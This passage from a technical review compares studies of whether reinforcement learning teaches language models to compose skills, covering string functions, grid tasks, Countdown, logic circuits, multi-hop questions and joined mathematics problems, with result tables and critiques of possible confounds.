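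RL added little. A model that had learned only single operations still scored 0% after RL. When supervised training had included compositions, GRPO improved pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points. The gain was largest at around 16 to 32 attempts and disappeared by 256. RL also led the model to write a greater variety of correct programs. Scores at depths 3 and 4 stayed flat under both GRPO and PPO, an older RL method.

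In the grid task, the starting model could find almost all the same solutions as the RL-trained model if it had 256 attempts. The string-function study had the opposite result, with the gap between the two models at depth 5 still growing at 1,024 attempts.

The flat results at greater depth are less surprising. A model trained without depth-3 examples solved only 1% of depth-3 problems in 64 attempts each. If RL started from that model, no more than about 1% of groups of 16 rollouts on those problems would contain a success. RL would then have had almost nothing to learn from at depth 3, however well it might teach composition when rewards are available.

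### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Abdulsalam and colleagues | Ma and Anand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Written out in the problem | Model chooses the steps | Model infers it from examples |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Small network trained from scratch | Qwen3 and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Success before RL | Some pairs solved | Some difficulty-1 problems solved | None from single operations; about 20% of pairs in 64 attempts after examples |
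| Token limit | 8,192 | 256 | None reported |
| Attempts in the sampling test | 1,024 | 1,024 | At least 256 |
| Test problems | 256 per depth | 16 per level | 500 per depth |
| Gain from RL with more attempts | Grows on deep problems | Remains on hard problems | Disappears |

The model and the number of attempts probably aren't the main reasons. Using a Llama model of the same size and generation as the one in the string-function study, Ma and Anand reproduced their findings about supervised training. If 1,024 attempts had been enough to hide a gain from RL, such a gain would also have been more likely to vanish in the other two studies.

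The token limit explains part of the difference between the grammar and string-function results. In the grammar experiment, the limit strongly favored shortcuts and kept the pretrained network from succeeding in its usual way. It can't explain the string-function result, because 8,192 tokens are more than enough to apply two functions to a short word.

The success rate before RL is a better candidate. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) varied this rate while keeping the task and the RL the same. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem uses two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a program rewards an answer only if every intermediate string is correct.

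Qu taught three small models two operations separately, until they got each right almost every time. Qu then trained some versions on 100 or 300 worked compositions. The table shows results on 150 new problems before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs.

| Model | Worked compositions | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
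| | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but gained nothing from RL until they had seen some compositions. After they had seen 100 examples, RL greatly increased both pass@1 and pass@64. The same testbed can therefore produce both the failure that Ma and Anand found and the kind of improvement that Yuan and colleagues found, depending on what the model can do before RL.

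Gemma seems to be an exception, since it improved without any worked compositions. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. On a test of 150 new problems that were equally hard, it would still have about a 64% chance of solving none. A score of zero on a test set is therefore weak evidence that RL will have nothing to reinforce.

Qu's experiment also raises doubts about testing operations one at a time, because a model that fails such a test may still be able to use the operation in a composition. Some versions of the model learned the second operation only from 300 worked compositions. They got it right at most 1% of the time on its own but could sometimes use it correctly within a longer problem, and RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%.

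But the starting model's success rate can't fully explain the grid-task results. After supervised training on compositions, Ma and Anand's grid model could solve about a fifth of the depth-2 problems within 64 attempts, so it had successes to learn from, yet RL added only 2.1 points. Qu's Qwen2.5 model started lower, at 7%, and gained 25 points.

The difference may depend on whether the model has to find the composition itself. In the string task, working outwards from the innermost function helps with every problem, so a reward on one pair can improve the model's answers on many others. In the grid task, the model has to recognise a particular combination of changes each time, and learning to spot a rotation with a colour change may not help much with a flip and a crop. Ma and Anand also contrast their study with earlier ones, which used simpler nesting.

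However, writing out the composition isn't enough by itself. The composition problems in *Select and Improve* also stated their parts in order, but RL helped only when supervised training had already included some compositions.

The studies also differ in how closely other researchers can check them. Yuan and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and listed the code for every function. Abdulsalam and colleagues have a detailed preprint and plan to release their code later. An earlier version, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026), is in the programme of ICML 2026, another leading conference. Ma and Anand have so far presented only an abstract and a workshop poster, and their paper and code are still to come. They support their supervised results with large tests and several training runs, but the poster leaves out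 most details of the RL, including which depths it rewarded. Qu's study is a preprint on small models and only two operations.

An experiment with the string functions could separate the remaining explanations. In one group of problems, the model would see the composition and predict the output, as in Yuan and colleagues' work. In the other, it would see several input strings with their outputs and identify the functions that produced the change, with only irreducible compositions included. Researchers would give the same model enough worked examples to start at, say, 5% accuracy on both groups, then run the same RL on each and compare the results at up to 1,024 attempts. If RL produced a lasting gain only when the model was given the composition, the need to infer it would explain much of the conflict. If the gains were similar, the more likely causes would be the grid operations themselves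 or the way Ma and Anand trained their models.

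## How far the results carry over to other tasks

If changing the task from strings to grids can reverse a result, neither testbed may be a good guide to mathematics or programming. Some researchers have checked this by training a model on one task and testing it on another, to see whether what it learned transfers. Others have repeated a comparison from the testbeds on a different task. If the repeated comparison gives the same result, the finding is more general, but this doesn't show that practice on strings would help a model with other tasks.

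### From strings to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues tested whether RL on strings would help with Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared four models, none of which practised Countdown during RL. Three had supervised training on both the string functions and the basics of Countdown, while the fourth learned only the string functions. The basics were apparently two-number puzzles, the smallest in the study, such as making 74 from 32 and 42.

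The table shows average accuracy over 32 answers per puzzle, with 128 puzzles of each size.

| Supervised training | RL on strings | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Fails | Fails |
| Strings and Countdown basics | None | about 17% | near 0% |
| Strings and Countdown basics | Single functions | about 20% | near 0% |
| Strings and Countdown basics | Single functions and pairs | about 35% | about 6% |

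RL on single functions added about 3 points, which could be noise with so few puzzles. RL that also included compositions of two functions doubled the original score, so the benefit came from practising composition rather than from RL on strings in general. The benefit also can't have come just from learning to read nested functions, because Countdown has none and the model has to find the operations and their order itself. Yuan and colleagues conclude that composition is a general skill that the model can apply to any operations it knows.

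The model may have learned something simpler, such as to work for longer. Two numbers can be combined in six ways with the four arithmetic operations, three numbers in at most 108 ways, and four in at most 3,888. If a model tries expressions roughly at random, trying twice as many will nearly double a low success rate. That alone could raise the success rate on three numbers from 17% to 35%. This explanation fits the four-number result less well, unless "near 0%" means about 3%.

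RL on pairs of functions may also have taught the model not to stop after one operation. Worked solutions to two-number puzzles, like those to single string functions, end after one operation, and a model that learned to stop there would do badly on larger puzzles. RL on single functions could not have corrected this.

Both explanations still involve transfer, but of persistence more than composition. Running RL on single functions applied to very long strings could separate the two, because it would reward long, orderly working without requiring the model to combine anything. If Countdown scores rose just as much, composition would explain little of the improvement.

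The model trained only on strings failed completely at Countdown, and Yuan and colleagues infer that a model needs a task's basic skills before composition can transfer to it. That is plausible, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could surely already add and multiply small numbers. The string problems required answers in JSON, while Countdown required an equation between special tags. After so much training on strings, the model may have failed because it used the wrong format or no longer searched for an equation. Training on the Countdown basics would have fixed either problem.

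### Logic circuits in a pretrained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment with Qwen3-4B, this time having the model simplify logic circuits. This tests whether RL also produces useful shortcuts in a pretrained model about a hundred times larger than the grammar model. It doesn't test transfer from the grammar, since Qwen3-4B never trained on it.

The researchers replaced the names of the gates (and, or, xor) with meaningless tokens and taught their meanings in a supervised stage that removed one gate at a time. RL then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. On circuits that were one, two, three and four gates too long to simplify within that limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. A program checked every step with exact Boolean algebra and found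 that no success depended on an invalid step.

The next table shows how often the model correctly used four shortcuts where they applied, on test circuits with changing variable names. The examples in the supervised stage used none of these shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
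| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, part of the expression is always true or always false and can be dropped. The fourth, called absorption, has no such part. The model therefore extended what it had learned to a closely related rule but not to a different kind of rule.

The samples are small, so 7 successes out of 9 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%, and none out of 11 with a rate as high as 24%. A shortcut that RL didn't require may also have occurred and been rewarded in some training circuits, so the third rule might not have been entirely new.

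Qwen3-4B was probably trained on text about Boolean algebra, so RL may only have helped it recall textbook rules. The failure on absorption is evidence against this, because absorption is one of the standard laws in those textbooks. As with the grammar, though, the model partly learned to give shorter answers because of the token limit.

### New operations, stories and software tools

He and colleagues tested whether practice on data structures would help with tasks that also need a new operation. They trained a model to build search trees from single numbers, then asked it to build k-d trees, which organise points in two dimensions. The new operation here is splitting a set of points along one of the dimensions. They also changed the task of linking numbers that differ by more than a threshold, so that the model had to calculate straight-line distances between points.

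Training on the simpler versions produced only small gains in both cases. Training directly on the new tasks helped much more, so the model was able to learn them. He et al. conclude that practice on compositions isn't enough when a task needs new skills.

They also rewrote the original tasks as stories. In one, patients call a clinic to book appointments, and the model has to store their names and times in a search tree. In another, a spaceship travels between planets through tunnels. The gains were again modest, even though the appointment problem needs no new operation once the model has translated it into a tree. The spaceship problem also changed the rule. In training, the model linked numbers that were far apart, but in the story, tunnels connect planets that are close together. A model that had learned the original rule well might have applied it in reverse.

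Their most practical experiment used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. The researchers trained one model on 300 requests that each needed a single call and another on 300 that each needed several, then tested both on 300 new requests. The model trained on single calls did poorly when a request needed several, while the other did well on both kinds.

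This matches their results on data structures, but the requests hardly involve composition. A typical request asks for the weather in several cities, and the model can write each call without knowing the result of any other. The pilot tests whether a model can recognise that it needs several calls, not whether it can pass information between them. At the settings of the main experiments, the model would also have seen each training request about 13 times, which would have given it plenty of practice at always writing exactly one call. He and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

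### From invented families to real questions

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to natural text. The training questions were generated from templates and concerned invented people. One asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The prompt includes articles about all 25 people in the invented world, so the model has to find the right articles and combine their facts. This training set had 10,000 questions, each needing one to nine steps.

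The researchers ran GRPO on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then tested them on five sets of more realistic questions, mostly based on Wikipedia. The prompts again contained the necessary facts, along with irrelevant paragraphs. Scores rose on all five sets. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 56–131% of its starting score.

Since the people were invented, the model can't have learned any facts that the real questions needed. Kabra and colleagues conclude that it learned to compose knowledge, and they found that its answers contained more correct intermediate facts as training went on. Supervised training on worked solutions to the invented questions improved performance on those questions but not on the real ones.

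RL on arithmetic word problems or puzzles about who is lying also helped with the real questions, which suggests a broader explanation, since neither task involves looking up facts in a set of articles. These tasks may share composition with the real questions, but they may also share a need for careful reading, longer reasoning or answers in the required form. Better formatting accounted for part of the gain in one model. A comparison with RL on invented questions that need only one fact would show how much chaining facts together matters.

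RL on real questions of the same kind still worked better than RL on invented ones, although real questions are more expensive to collect. Shin and colleagues improved performance on MuSiQue, one of the same question sets, through self-training without RL, but they gave the model each question already divided into parts.

### Joining mathematics problems

A more direct way to bring composition into natural tasks is to combine existing problems. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second is to simplify an expression containing the number 1. In the joined problem, X stands for the first answer and Y replaces the 1, with Y defined as 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to find Y, but the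 reward depends only on the answer to the second.

The researchers trained four Qwen3 base models with GRPO, either on the original problems or on an equal number of joined ones, with the same number of updates. They then tested the models on ordinary problems from four sets of hard mathematics questions and two broader tests of science and other subjects. The table shows average scores over all six.

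| Model size (parameters) | RL on original problems | RL on joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 28.1% | 30.3% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| 14 billion | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| 30 billion | 29.2% | 40.7% |

RL on joined problems helped models of every size. Xu and colleagues say larger models benefit more, but this depends heavily on the largest model, which gained 11.5 points while the other three gained between 2 and 3.5. After RL on the original problems, the largest model did worse than the model with 8 billion parameters, and on mathematics it did worse than even the smallest, so its large gain may partly reflect a poor baseline.

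These gains may come from the added difficulty of the composed problems rather than from composition itself. For about 75% of the original problems, the smallest model's rollouts were soon all correct during RL. Such problems give GRPO no training signal, so only about 3,000 of the 12,000 were still useful. Joining two problems makes a harder one, so more groups of rollouts include both successes and failures. Any other source of suitably hard problems might help just as much.

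Xu and colleagues ran two controls with the smallest model. When they put two problems in one prompt without linking them, the average score fell to 24.8%. When they linked the problems but supplied the first answer, the score was 28.0%, about the same as with the original problems. They conclude that the model has to work out the first answer and use it. But supplying that answer also makes the problem easy again, so this control can't separate the effect of composition from that of difficulty. A better comparison would use single problems that the model solves as often as the joined ones.

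Some evidence suggests that the results don't depend only on how difficult the training problems are. Problems made by joining three originals are harder than pairs, but training on them from the start gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on pairs. Training on single problems, then pairs, then triples worked much better, reaching 36.4%, although this model also trained for longer.

The models trained on pairs also did much better on new problems with three parts. The smallest model scored 69% after RL on pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. This resembles the string-function result, in which RL on pairs helped with deeper compositions. But the test problems use the same artificial wording as the training problems, so some of the gain may come from getting used to sentences like "Y is 6 less than X". The smaller gains on ordinary problems are better evidence that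 something useful transferred.

Xu et al. also joined physics problems to mathematics problems. A model trained on these joined problems averaged 32.6%, compared with 29.5% for one trained on mathematics and then physics, and 26.8% for one trained on a mixture of the two.

### Combining skills in text and images

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts both text and images, to calculate the areas of shapes and to find the shape on a grid that is closest to a given one. The test asked for the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour, which requires both skills. Training never included a problem that combined them.

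| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| SFT | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| RL | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |

Rewarding separate operations helped models solve combined problems in the text tasks but did little for compositions in the string-function study. The text models, however, could already solve almost half of the combined problems before training. They knew how to put the parts together, so getting better at each part was enough. The same may be true of Wang and colleagues' models, which improved at long algebraic expressions after RL on single operations.

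Li and colleagues attribute the collapse after SFT to forgetting, but the models may only have learned to write the kind of solution they saw in training, which answered one question and stopped. Lin and colleagues found something similar in a card game, where fine-tuned models could still play but ignored changes to the rules. If a few combined examples quickly restored the score, that would favour this explanation over forgetting.

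Even the 93% should be interpreted with some care, because the combined problems don't require the whole of both skills. The same small model got only 82% of text problems right when it had to give the position of the nearest shape. It can do better on the combined problems because they ask for an area, so it has to identify the nearest shape but not report its position.

Much of the weakness with images probably comes from misreading the image rather than from failing to combine operations. After RL on image problems, the small model found the right grid position only 49.6% of the time, so it would have failed many combined problems even if it had combined the operations perfectly. Li and colleagues got better results by having the model describe the image in words before reasoning, and by rewarding accurate descriptions. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language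 Models* (2026) examined other models on image captions and likewise found that difficulty combining elements explains only part of their errors.

Skills learned from text hardly carried over directly to images. After RL on text alone, the larger model scored 28% on areas in images and about 5% on positions. Text practice was more useful as preparation for RL on images. When the small model had RL on text first, its score on positions rose from 49.6% to 64.4%.

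### Comparing released models

Kong and colleagues looked for signs of composition in two released models that others had trained. They treated Qwen3-4B as the supervised model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 as the RL model. They collected 643 mathematics problems, from grade-school questions to recent competition problems, and had both models solve them. Another language model then listed the basic mathematical skills used in the solutions and labelled each step with one of them.

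Kong and colleagues represented each solution as a sequence of skills, such as "set up an equation, split into cases, substitute back", and counted the different sequences of each length. The RL model's solutions contained more distinct sequences of two and three skills than the other model's, but about as many longer ones. They interpret this as a sign that RL makes it easier to combine the same steps in different ways.

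The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two models differ in more than RL. Kabra and colleagues note that Qwen3 models had already trained extensively on synthetic reasoning data, so the first model doesn't show the effect of supervised training alone. The developers may also have changed the data, the length of training or the style of answer between the two releases. In the string experiments, by contrast, Kong et al. could start from one model and change only the RL data.

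One problem with the measure is that a model will also produce many different pairs of steps if it switches between approaches, makes mistakes and starts again, even if this doesn't help it reach the answer. These results would be more informative if the new pairs occurred mainly in correct solutions. How finely the labelling model divides the steps also affects the results.

Longer solutions would also contain more pairs, but length probably isn't the whole explanation, because longer solutions would normally contain more distinct long sequences as well, and the two models were about equal on those.

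### Why natural tasks are harder to study

The first difficulty is that researchers don't agree on where one natural skill ends and another begins. Xu and colleagues treat a whole mathematics problem as one part of a composition. But finding the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3 involves splitting into two cases, solving an equation in each and adding the results, so a joined problem of "depth 2" may need a dozen steps. Without agreement on what counts as one step, researchers can't be sure that a test combination is new. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that in real reasoning, skills are "less clearly delineated and compositional structures are more varied" than in their testbed.

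Pretraining makes this worse. All the studies of natural tasks described here used Qwen models, and outsiders don't know exactly what those models were trained on. Yuan et al. chose a Llama model for their string experiments partly because earlier work had found it less prone to this problem.

Natural answers are also harder to check. Xu et al. can join two problems only if the first has a numerical answer and the second contains a number to replace. This excludes most requests for advice, explanations or essays. Intermediate steps are even harder to check. He et al. tried making their model report each intermediate state in a fixed format, but its final accuracy fell, so they went back to scoring only the last answer.

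Choosing the steps may be the most important difficulty. The string problems list the functions in order, the joined mathematics problems state how the parts connect, and the questions about invented families spell out the chain of relations. But someone writing a proof has to decide which earlier results are relevant and how to arrange them, and someone fixing a program has to find the faulty code first. Both examples come from He and colleagues, who use them to argue for training on whole tasks, although their own experiments specify the operations in advance. Shin and colleagues also leave open how a model could discover the right way to divide a problem.

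Some evidence suggests that RL helps less with choosing steps than with carrying them out. Qu describes work that separated mathematical problem solving into planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. RL mainly made models more reliable at carrying out plans for problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning held them back on unfamiliar ones. The OMEGA results, where combined problems could require a new idea, are consistent with this. Countdown and the logic circuits are more encouraging because the model has to choose its own steps in both, but each has only a handful of operations.

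Kong and colleagues write that "synthetic tasks are not a substitute for real benchmarks". They use synthetic tasks to isolate causes, and suggest extending the same controls to mathematics, programming and software tools.

### Small models and frontier systems

The models in these testbeds have between about 14 million and 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Many of the RL runs last only 30 to a few hundred steps. Leading AI companies train much larger models on far more varied tasks, so a failure in a testbed doesn't show that current frontier systems would fail at the same thing.

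Some weaknesses shrink with fairly small increases in size, as the one on right-heavy expressions did in Park and colleagues' Countdown experiments.

The successes don't necessarily extend to larger models either. A frontier model might combine simple string functions correctly on its first attempt once it knows what they do. It would then have almost nothing to learn from RL on those problems, and comparing it before and after training would show no new skill, even if RL might produce one on harder tasks. A fair test would need operations or combinations hard enough that the model usually fails before RL but succeeds often enough to earn some rewards.
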